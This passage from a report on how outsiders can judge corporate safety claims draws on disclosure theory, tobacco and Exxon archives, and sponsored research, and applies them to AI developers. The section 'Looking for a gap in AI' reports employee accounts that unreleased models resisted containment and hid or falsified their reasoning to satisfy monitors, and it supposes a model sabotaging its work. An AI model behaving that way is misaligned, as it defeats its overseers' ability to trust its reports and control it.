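Most readers of safety documents get no feedback on whether their trust was justified. A customer who reads a system card will probably never find out which test results the developer left out, whereas a diner who trusts a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene report may be ill by morning. According to Dranove and Jin, restaurants did not usually display these reports either until regulators made them. Patients may assume that their own hospital is above average, so an average hospital has little to gain by publishing its rating.

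Unravelling also depends on conditions that AI often breaks:

| Condition | The difficulty in AI |
|---|---|
| Disclosure costs nothing | A full account may give away trade secrets or help an attacker |
| The company knows how good its product is | Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would undermine human control |
| Quality has one scale | A model may refuse every request about weapons and still delete customers' files |
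| The public understands what it reads and can verify it | Outsiders often need expert help and access to the company's systems |
| The public knows how much products vary | Nobody outside the companies knows how dangerous their unreleased models are |

A company can justify its silence by saying that disclosure would do harm, and sometimes it is right. A developer that has found a way to make a virus deadlier should not publish the method to prove that it tested for that risk. But once customers know that careful companies withhold some things, a company with something to hide can give the same explanation.

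A company can also avoid having bad news to disclose. Dranove and Jin observe that if the law requires a drug company to publish every study of side effects, it may run fewer studies. A developer under a similar rule might never run the test most likely to embarrass it. A developer with an excellent result may also hesitate to publish it, since customers will expect the next model to do as well, and it might not.

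Companies may also keep quiet about a danger their whole industry shares. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A maker that proved its brand was the least harmful would also have reminded customers that any brand could kill them. AI companies have been more willing to discuss catastrophe, but a developer whose agents leak fewer passwords than a rival's might still not want customers to think about leaked passwords.

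An outsider can allow for legitimate secrecy by asking how often a developer with good results would have stayed silent. Suppose that half of all developers have a worrying result and that 90% of those stay silent. If only 10% of the developers with good results stay silent, a silent developer has a 90% chance of having a worrying result. If 60% of the developers with good results stay silent to protect trade secrets or security, that chance falls to 60%.

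A company's silence is more suspicious on some subjects than on others. Almost any responsible company would have withheld the method of attacking encryption, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But few companies with nothing to hide would have withheld the dates of their discoveries, unless the government had asked them to.

### How the theory reached AI

Researchers applied these ideas to AI before most of the current safety documents existed. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argued that statements of principle were not enough and that developers needed ways to make claims others could verify. Its proposals included audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared records of incidents. In economic terms, these were meant to move developers' claims from cheap talk toward verifiable disclosure.

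Three years later, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals in *Decoding Intentions*, sorting the signals by when the speaker bears the cost. A company can make a public promise that would be costly to break, incur a sunk cost at the start, spread the cost over several years, or bear a cost up front that it can reduce later by its own actions. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, although Toner was a director of OpenAI at the time.

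Anthropic's decision to hold back a product that could have been first to market was expensive, and a company that cared nothing for safety would have been less likely to make it. That is evidence about Anthropic at the time. The company has since dropped its promises to slow down or stop on its own, and it now faces different pressures, so the delay is a less reliable guide to how it would act today.

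Later work is less hopeful about what companies can achieve by publishing more. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) found that many AI laboratories still disclosed too little about their testing and decision-making for outsiders to verify their safety claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They add that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose that independent auditors examine the confidential evidence.

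If Brundage and colleagues are right, the unravelling argument is much weaker, because even a candid developer cannot prove its safety claims to the public directly. The public therefore cannot treat every gap in a system card as an admission.

### Imitation

When people rely on a sign of honesty, the reward for showing it can grow until the sign is worth faking. In the example of the incident log, being believed was worth $100 million and faking the log cost a misleading developer $150 million. If governments start giving contracts to developers that publish logs, so that being believed is worth $200 million while faking the log still costs $150 million, the misleading developer will fake it.

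The same thing could happen to the published test plan. As before, the outsider in the table starts at 50%, and the figures are invented.

| Stage | Candid developers with a plan | Misleading developers with a plan | Chance of candour if there is a plan | Chance of candour if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few developers try it | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Large customers ask for it | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
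| Consultants sell a template | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |

By the last stage, a developer gains almost nothing from having a plan but looks very bad without one. An outsider who learned in the first stage that test plans were a good sign, and never revised that view, would now trust nine out of ten misleading developers. In Spence's model, employers do revise their beliefs. They keep comparing the signals they saw with how the workers turned out, and they hold a belief only while new evidence supports it. But people who read safety claims have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

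Some imitators produce the right numbers without the quality those numbers are meant to measure. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that public report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves a hospital's figures without improving its care. They also describe a theory in which companies improve whatever they have to report and neglect the rest. An AI developer could stop testing its model in the languages where it behaves worst, or train the model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could also decline into box-ticking.

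Some signs of accuracy stay useful longer than others because they are harder to imitate. A misleading developer can copy the layout of a good system card in an afternoon. A record of forecasts that came true is harder to copy, because the developer must make the forecasts before it knows the results. Faking a checkable number is also riskier than using a misleading adjective, because a customer's own logs might contradict the number.

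Another reason internal documents are hard to imitate is that the people who wrote them were usually not trying to impress outsiders. An engineer who tells a colleague that a test failed has little reason to make the result sound better for the press. This advantage can disappear too. Once a company's lawyers warn employees that their messages may be read aloud in court, some will write with the court in mind and others will call instead of writing.

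## What companies knew and what they said: tobacco and oil

Internal documents can settle whether a false safety claim was dishonest or merely mistaken, which public statements leave open. If the solvent maker tells the town that its water is safe and the water proves to be contaminated, the company may simply have been wrong. That is much harder to believe if its own engineer had told the managers a month earlier that a tank was leaking into the groundwater.

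The private-public gap is the difference between what a company concludes internally and what it tells outsiders. A wide gap is the strongest evidence that a statement aimed to reassure, because the internal conclusions show what the company believed at the time. Such gaps are also much more common at misleading companies than at candid ones.

Comparing a company's public and private statements is fair only if both address the same question at about the same time, and if the people who approved the public statement knew about the private one. Some differences are innocent, since any summary leaves things out. Under Fischhoff's test, an omission matters if knowing the missing conclusion would have changed what the audience did.

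Finding no gap between what a company knew and what it said proves much less than finding one. Private papers would not have exposed a lie in the British government's campaign to reassure the public about beef, because ministers believed the risk was remote.

### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Medical studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had just produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The Washington Times (2009), citing court records, reported that the executives were looking for a way to deflect the public's growing worries. They turned to John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it,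 and that they could use research to create doubt.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they put their customers' health above every other consideration in their business. They also wrote that experts disagreed about what caused lung cancer, that nobody had proved cigarettes were a cause, and that "we believe the products we make are not injurious to health". They promised to help fund research into smoking and health, and announced a new body to organise it, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

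The promise of research was probably more reassuring than the denial. A smoker who read it could conclude that the question was still open, that serious people were working on it, that somebody would speak up if the answer was bad, and that there was no need to quit in the meantime. But the companies set no deadline, did not say what they would accept as proof and did not commit to acting on it. They kept selling cigarettes and could keep calling for more research for as long as they liked, because scientists can always find something else to study.

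Companies that wanted an answer could instead have named a panel of outside doctors and promised to print a warning on every packet if the panel decided by 1957 that smoking probably caused cancer. Smokers would then have known when to expect a verdict, and the companies would have had something to lose.

A promise to fund research is not by itself a sign of bad faith. The evidence in January 1954 was incomplete, and the committee went on to fund real scientists. When the US government later sued the companies, they argued that their pledges were not false when made and that they had kept them over the following decades. Readers cannot tell from the advertisement's wording whether the companies were right, because an honest company might have published much the same text.

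### What the cigarette companies wrote privately

The companies' internal documents reveal more. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed published research for the company and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry met researchers inside and outside cigarette companies in North America, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1969 staff at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

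Teague's survey is weak evidence on its own because it was one chemist's reading of other people's studies, and "tended to confirm" falls short of certainty. The 1958 report shows that informed people had mostly made up their minds while the industry was telling smokers that experts were divided. The 1969 paper is the most damaging of the three because its authors described the effect they wanted and chose a message to produce it. They could not claim that the science was unsettled, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer.

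The government brought its case in 1999 under a law against racketeering, and the trial lasted nine months. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the companies had falsely denied, distorted and minimised the harm of smoking for decades. She accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, although the evidence was growing. But she found that the companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny the link between smoking and disease, "even though their internal documents recognized its existence".

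Kessler compared the companies' statements with what the companies themselves believed, whether or not others yet agreed. Before 1964 a cigarette maker could say that there was no proof and find a respectable scientist who agreed, but the statement was not candid if the company's own staff thought the link was real.

Kessler found a scheme to defraud consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government listed. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she held Liggett, the smallest of the companies, not liable. She also found that executives and lawyers had directed some of the industry's joint research, which smokers could not have guessed from the Frank Statement. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, but the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes that, because of appeals and delays, the corrections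 did not appear in newspapers or on television until 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the original advertisement.

### Exxon's papers and the advertisements

Scientists at the oil company Exxon published climate research in academic journals, and some contributed to the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. In 2015, journalists uncovered internal memos about global warming. The company, which had become ExxonMobil after merging with Mobil in 1999, accused the journalists of picking out statements that suited them and invited the public to read all the documents.

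Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, collected 187 documents: internal papers, peer-reviewed articles, other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion pieces. The advertorials appeared in The New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

The researchers classified the documents by whether their writers acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans. They classified views on its seriousness the same way, and noted which documents expressed doubt that it could be solved. One researcher read every document, and both independently classified a random sample of 36. In that sample, they agreed on 89% of the overall positions on whether humans were causing climate change. Both readers were study authors, but they published the quotations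 behind their judgements, so anyone can check them.

The researchers also had to decide when doubt was reasonable. Questioning global warming was reasonable caution in 1980, but by 2000 it meant ignoring a great deal of evidence. They therefore excused doubts about whether the world was warming if the document dated from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about whether humans were responsible if it dated from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC reached those conclusions in 1990 and 1995 respectively.

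| Type of document | Documents | Number taking a position on human-caused warming | Share of those that acknowledged it | Share of all documents doubting it could be solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed articles | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertorials that took a position on human-caused warming expressed doubt. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto agreement on cutting emissions, Mobil told readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". "Unsettled Science", a 2000 advertorial, used a graph of past sea temperatures from the ocean scientist Lloyd Keigwin. Keigwin called this use of the data "very misleading" because the data came from the Sargasso Sea, a small part of the Atlantic,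 and had no bearing on whether humans were warming the planet.

The figure of 80% for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 11 of 18 internal papers both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, 4 only doubted it and 3 only acknowledged it. An internal Exxon briefing from 1982 shows why so many papers did both. It said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but also that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the earth by about 1.3°C to 3.1°C. So in the early 1980s Exxon's managers knew of a likely danger with real uncertainties, but years later newspaper readers heard mainly about the uncertainties.

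The company's academic papers do little to close the gap, because few members of the public saw them. Supran and Oreskes found that the typical peer-reviewed article had 21 citations, which suggests that at most a few hundred people had read it. The New York Times had millions of readers, and each advertorial cost about $31,000 in 2016 dollars. An outsider looking for a gap should therefore compare what a company tells specialists with what it tells everyone else, even when all of it is public.

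### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines how good the company's private knowledge was. It covers 16 projections of future temperatures from 12 documents by the company's scientists. Seven of the documents were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were papers from 1985 to 2003. The scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

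The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. Ten of the 16 were statistically consistent with the actual warming. Four had predicted too little warming and two too much. Some forecasters were wrong only because they misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. When the researchers allowed for this, 12 of the 16 projections were consistent.

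They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of simply predicting that nothing will change:

Skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of predicting no change)

Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C a decade and a scientist predicted 0.25°C. The scientist's error is 0.05°C, and someone who predicted no warming would be wrong by 0.20°C. The skill score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and a negative score means the projection was less accurate than predicting no warming.

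| | Projections by or reported by company scientists | Independent projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill, allowing for actual emissions | 67% | 69% |

The models that the company's scientists built or ran themselves had an average skill score of 72%, or 75% after allowing for emissions. One projection from 1985 scored 99%.

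These scores are less relevant to the company's aim than they look. Exxon's managers could not have known in 1982 how well their scientists would score in 2019, and a company can believe a forecast that turns out to be wrong. But they could have known that their own scientists agreed with independent ones, which makes it hard to argue that the company dismissed its research as eccentric.

The company's scientists had also estimated when the human effect on the climate would become detectable. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, the median estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that scientists had detected the effect. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, still wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. That doubt had been reasonable in 1982, but the company's own scientists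 had expected it to be resolved by about 2000.

Supran and colleagues go too far when they write that Exxon's scientists "did not particularly emphasize uncertainty" to management. They support this with a margin of 21% around the projections, but that figure measures how precisely one can calculate the average of all the projections, not how unsure the scientists were about each one. The range in the 1982 briefing runs about 40% either side of its midpoint. Two of the researchers had themselves written in 2017 that Exxon's scientists and managers tended to focus on the uncertainties. Their better point is that the scientists' ranges did not include zero warming, and nobody inside the company had concluded that warming would not happen.

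### ExxonMobil's objections

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a reply to the first study. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes his argument. Swarup objected that the researchers had examined only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had assembled, and that they had blamed Exxon for advertisements Mobil placed before the merger.

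Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that a small sample was unavoidable because at most 4% of the companies' advertorials took any position on climate change. A biased collection would still be a problem, however, and they ran a much wider search. *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* covers 1,448 advertisements. The wider search lowered the share expressing doubt in the original period from 81% to 72%. Including advertisements from every year lowered it to 51%, with 38% acknowledging human-caused warming. Swarup's complaint therefore had some merit, although the advertorials still expressed doubt far more often than the scientific papers did.

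The objection about Mobil is more serious. A gap between private and public statements counts as evidence only if the same company made both, but most of the internal documents came from Exxon, while the New York Times advertorials before 1999 came from Mobil. Mobil's advertising department did not necessarily know in 1997 what Exxon's scientists knew in 1982.

Supran and Oreskes responded by citing an internal Mobil report from 1983. The report described the scientific concerns, noted considerable uncertainty about how severe the effects would be, and warned that national alarm could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry group's primer, which rejected the arguments of climate contrarians. These documents show that people at Mobil understood the mainstream view, but Mobil's record is much thinner than Exxon's. The case is strongest after 1999, when the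 merged company employed Exxon's scientists and still published the Sargasso Sea graph.

Swarup also cited a critical review of the study's methods without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid for it. The researchers have interests of their own. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in those companies.

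When the second study came out, company spokesman Todd Spitler said critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Scientific American reported the company's view that the findings only showed its scientists keeping pace with the field. This is a defence against the charge that Exxon knew something nobody else did, but it makes it easier to prove the charge that the company's advertisements did not match what its scientists knew.

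Spitler also pointed to a case that ExxonMobil won in New York in 2019, in which the judge praised the company's culture of disciplined analysis. That case concerned what ExxonMobil had told investors about its finances. Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023) quotes the judge's remark that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

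### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The documents came out too late to help most of the people they concerned. Someone who was 30 when the Frank Statement appeared was 74 in 1998, when legal settlements forced the cigarette companies to open their files. The earliest Exxon memos were almost 40 years old when journalists published them. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, a study of the cigarette companies' files, notes that the companies still withhold some important papers by claiming legal privilege or confidentiality.

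Which companies we hear about also depends on lawsuits and journalism. People sue after they are harmed, and reporters look for contradictions. There was no scandal when a company promptly announced a danger, hid one that never materialised, or destroyed its files in time. The tobacco and oil cases show that a large gap between what a company knows and what it says can last for decades, but not how common such gaps are.

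Even a complete archive can mislead, because people in the same organisation believe different things. Suppose 3,000 people at a company write about the safety of its product, and 2% of them think it is dangerous. A thorough search will find alarming messages from 60 people, enough for a newspaper series, even though the other 2,940 disagreed. The 60 may still be right, particularly if they ran the tests.

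It therefore matters who wrote a document, who read it and whether the company acted on it. Exxon's 1982 briefing is stronger evidence than a lone engineer's email would be, because the company circulated it widely among its managers, and one of them presented the briefing's temperature graph again at an internal conference in 1984.

### Looking for a gap in AI

An AI developer would have a private-public gap if its safety team estimated a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its work, while the developer called the danger very low in its risk report. Drafts of a system card could also reveal a gap if somebody had deleted the worst results before publication, as happened with the EPA's press releases about the air in New York. In other cases, the public claim could be the more alarming one. If executives warned Congress about a catastrophe but privately forecast a negligible chance of it,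 their warnings would look like advertising.

No such documents have come to light about the strongest unreleased AI models, but there are reports of what employees think. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to the report, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

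The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company denied that employees have these doubts, but companies often decline to discuss what their staff think, so the lack of a denial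 doesn't confirm them.

The Axios report is much weaker evidence than the tobacco record. Kessler could read dated documents, see who had written them and hear the companies' lawyers contest them. Readers of the Axios report cannot tell how many of the sources had worked with the models, or how many of their colleagues would disagree. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the report appeared while the companies were still deciding what to do with the models, rather than forty years later.

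The AI companies' public position also differs from that of the cigarette makers, who told smokers that their products were not harmful. Mills notes that Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's head of alignment research repeated Amodei's warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Neither company appears to have told the public that the unreleased models were ready for release. Employees who doubt that the models are ready may therefore be agreeing with their employers.

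Still, a company can acknowledge danger in general while keeping quiet about a particular danger. From 2005 onwards, most of the ExxonMobil advertorials that acknowledged climate change referred to its "risks", but Supran and Oreskes found that none explicitly said it was real and caused by humans. AI executives have been far more direct. But a customer or regulator who hears that AI is advancing too fast does not learn from this that a particular model got out of its test environment, how often it did, or what it did next.

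The companies will have to be more specific if they release one of these models. Its system card should then describe any containment failures and what the developer changed afterwards. If the card calls the risk low and omits failures that documents or named employees later confirm, outsiders will have found a gap between what the developer knew privately and what it said publicly. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, it may publish no system card, and outsiders will have no public claim to compare with what its employees believe.

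## Who pays for the evidence

A company can avoid a gap between what it knows and what it says by not investigating. If the solvent maker never tests the town's other five wells, no engineer's memo will contradict its press release. So an outsider judging the company's evidence also has to ask who chose what to study and who paid for the work.

Much sponsored research is honest and competent. Sponsors can still shape what readers learn from it without anyone writing a false sentence, because they often control decisions made before and after the scientific work.

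| The sponsor's choice | What the solvent maker might do |
|---|---|
| The question | Study whether the solvent irritates skin, not whether drinking it damages the liver |
| The comparison | Compare the town with another town that has solvent in its water |
| The stopping point | Follow residents for two years to look for a cancer that takes fifteen to develop |
| Publication | Publish the studies that found nothing and file the rest |
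| The named author | Have employees write the paper and ask a professor to sign it |

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every study is sound. Suppose the solvent does damage livers, and the company funds ten small studies, each with an even chance of missing the damage. About five will miss it. If the company publishes only those, readers will see five studies that found no damage, and will probably assume that there were no others. If that were true, the chance of all five missing real damage would be 1 in 32, so readers will reasonably conclude that the solvent is harmless.

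### Reviews of passive smoking

The best-known study of how a sponsor's money can affect research is about tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was meant to find out. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

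Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, these 29 made up 94% of all the reviews by affiliated authors, so there must have been 31 such reviews. By subtraction, unaffiliated authors wrote the other 75, of which 10 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

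| Authors | Found no harm | Reached another conclusion | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The odds that an affiliated review found no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, compared with 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the other reviews. The odds ratio is therefore about 94. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero estimated it at 88.4.

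Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as others to find no harm (94% versus 13%). The odds ratio of 88 is much larger because odds ratios far exceed ratios of probabilities when an outcome is common. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two affiliated reviews reached another conclusion. But even the bottom of that range is a very large effect.

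The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because cigarette companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. Which of these happened matters when judging the scientists, but much less to a reader of the reviews. Either way, the published reviews expressed more doubt than they would have if independent scientists had written them all.

Readers could not have identified the affected reviews by checking their quality either, since quality did not predict the conclusion. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Bero notes that sponsored studies favour their sponsors without being consistently worse in method. Bero attributes the difference to other factors, such as the question a study asks and the decision to publish it. Law firms working for cigarette companies, for example, paid for research on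 how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health. Each project could have been sound and still helped to suggest that something other than smoke was making people ill. At a meeting in London in 1988, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists around the world, organised partly by American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive".

Bero's funders included the American Cancer Society, which is not neutral about smoking, so hiding the authors' names from the assessors was a sensible protection against bias.

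### What DuPont and 3M did not publish

The makers of PFAS had less need for friendly reviews, because for decades hardly anyone else was studying their products. PFAS are a large family of chemicals used in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. People call them "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 documents from 1961 to 2006 that a lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained by suing DuPont. Many concern C8, a PFAS that DuPont bought from 3M and used to make Teflon.

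In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described C8 as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 the company's Haskell Laboratory recorded that two dogs had died after a single dose of a closely related chemical. DuPont marked such documents confidential and did not publish the results.

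In one case the company changed which test results counted as normal. A DuPont doctor found raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, nearly four times as often in employees who worked near Teflon as in those who worked elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories re-evaluate the tests. Their results were correlated, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently, and DuPont adopted the more permissive range, so fewer workers counted as abnormal. It then reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem related to the work.

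DuPont's statement to its employees about birth defects was carefully worded but left out relevant findings. A survey of eight pregnancies among exposed workers had found two babies with defects of the eyes or face. The company moved women away from C8, presented the move as a precaution, and wrote in April 1981: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." It promised to investigate further. Two cases in eight pregnancies can't prove a cause, so the sentence was defensible if "evidence" meant proof. But it badly failed Fischhoff's test for omissions, because a pregnant employee would have wanted to hear about the two babies.

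Gaber and colleagues conclude that these companies relied more on silence than on manufacturing doubt. They say they found no sign in the archive that the companies funded favourable research, but their table lists a 1996 study funded by 3M that found no clinical liver damage in exposed men. The archive is small and comes from a lawsuit against one of the companies. A chemical that is toxic in a laboratory is not necessarily dangerous in the traces that reach customers, so the 1970 memo does not prove DuPont knew it was harming the public.

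Silence did, however, stop other people from finding out. The researchers searched for work on PFAS toxicity published up to 2002 and found 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980. The public did not learn of the link between C8 and human diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, until 2011, after a legal settlement had forced DuPont to fund an independent panel. Haskell's scientists had been good enough to notice the early warnings, but their employer decided who would read them.

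### The glyphosate review

Readers can discount research that a company publishes under its own name, so a paper is more useful to the company if outsiders seem to have written it. In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that other papers had cited the review 614 times.

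In 2017 a lawsuit made some of Monsanto's emails public. In one from 2015, William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, suggested keeping down the cost of a new paper by having employees write it. Outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens recalled that the 2000 review had been handled this way. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes an email from the month after the review was published, in which a Monsanto official thanked seven employees for "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". The official planned to use the review to defend Roundup around the world.

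The journal retracted the review in late 2025, and some accounts of its reasons go further than the retraction notice. Nestle (2026), in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*, quotes the main grounds. Martin van den Berg, the editor responsible, wrote that Monsanto employees "may have contributed to the writing" without credit, and that the authors may have received payment they did not disclose. He also objected that their conclusion about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and left out other long-term studies. Nestle takes the notice to mean that the editors were convinced Monsanto had paid the authors, but van den Berg wrote only that they may have been paid. The New Lede says that the authors ignored published research, but the long-term studies they left out were also unpublished.

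Sixty-six scientists have asked the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues reply that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed this limit. They add that regulators who later saw all the studies reached similar conclusions, and that New York Medical College, where Williams worked, looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no support for it. They also point out that van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

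These are reasonable arguments about glyphosate, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. They are a much weaker defence of the paper, because a ghostwritten review can reach the right answer, and later agreement with its conclusion is not evidence of who wrote it. Heydens's email does not settle every detail, but it is hard to read "that is how we handled" the review as describing ordinary help with data.

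Both sides have interests a reader would want to know about. The later reviews that Borgert and colleagues cite in support include a 2015 paper led by Helmut Greim, which openly names a Monsanto employee as a co-author. Greim is also one of the 66, ten of whom declared interests from the past five years. The other 56 had nothing to declare, including Greim, whose 2015 paper fell outside that period. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis is examining that paper and one from 2013. Authors on both papers stand by them, and Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, calls the allegations absurd.

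On the other side, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, whose request led to the retraction, received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which Borgert and colleagues link to litigation campaigns against industry. Jason MacLean, who joined them in challenging the two later papers, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

The names on the 2000 review mattered more to some readers than to others. The European Food Safety Authority said in a 2017 statement, which Bayer quotes in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, that its experts had been "under no illusion" about the authors' links to companies. It had also considered about 700 references on toxicity to mammals. But a doctor or a Wikipedia editor who relied on Williams, Kroes and Munro for a second opinion may have mistaken Monsanto's opinion for an independent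 one.

Correction was also slow. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that the first complaint to reach him directly came from Kaurov and Oreskes in July 2025. By then the emails had been public for eight years. Kaurov suggested to AgFunderNews that everyone had assumed somebody else would ask.

### Declaring an interest

The usual remedy is to make authors disclose who paid them, as Barnes and Bero recommended. Three quarters of the articles they studied had not disclosed their funding. Without disclosure, readers can't allow for the sponsor's influence, but disclosure can also make advice worse.

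In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers weren't told about this incentive, and about $24 when the advisers knew the volunteers would be told. Volunteers who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of volunteers who weren't told.

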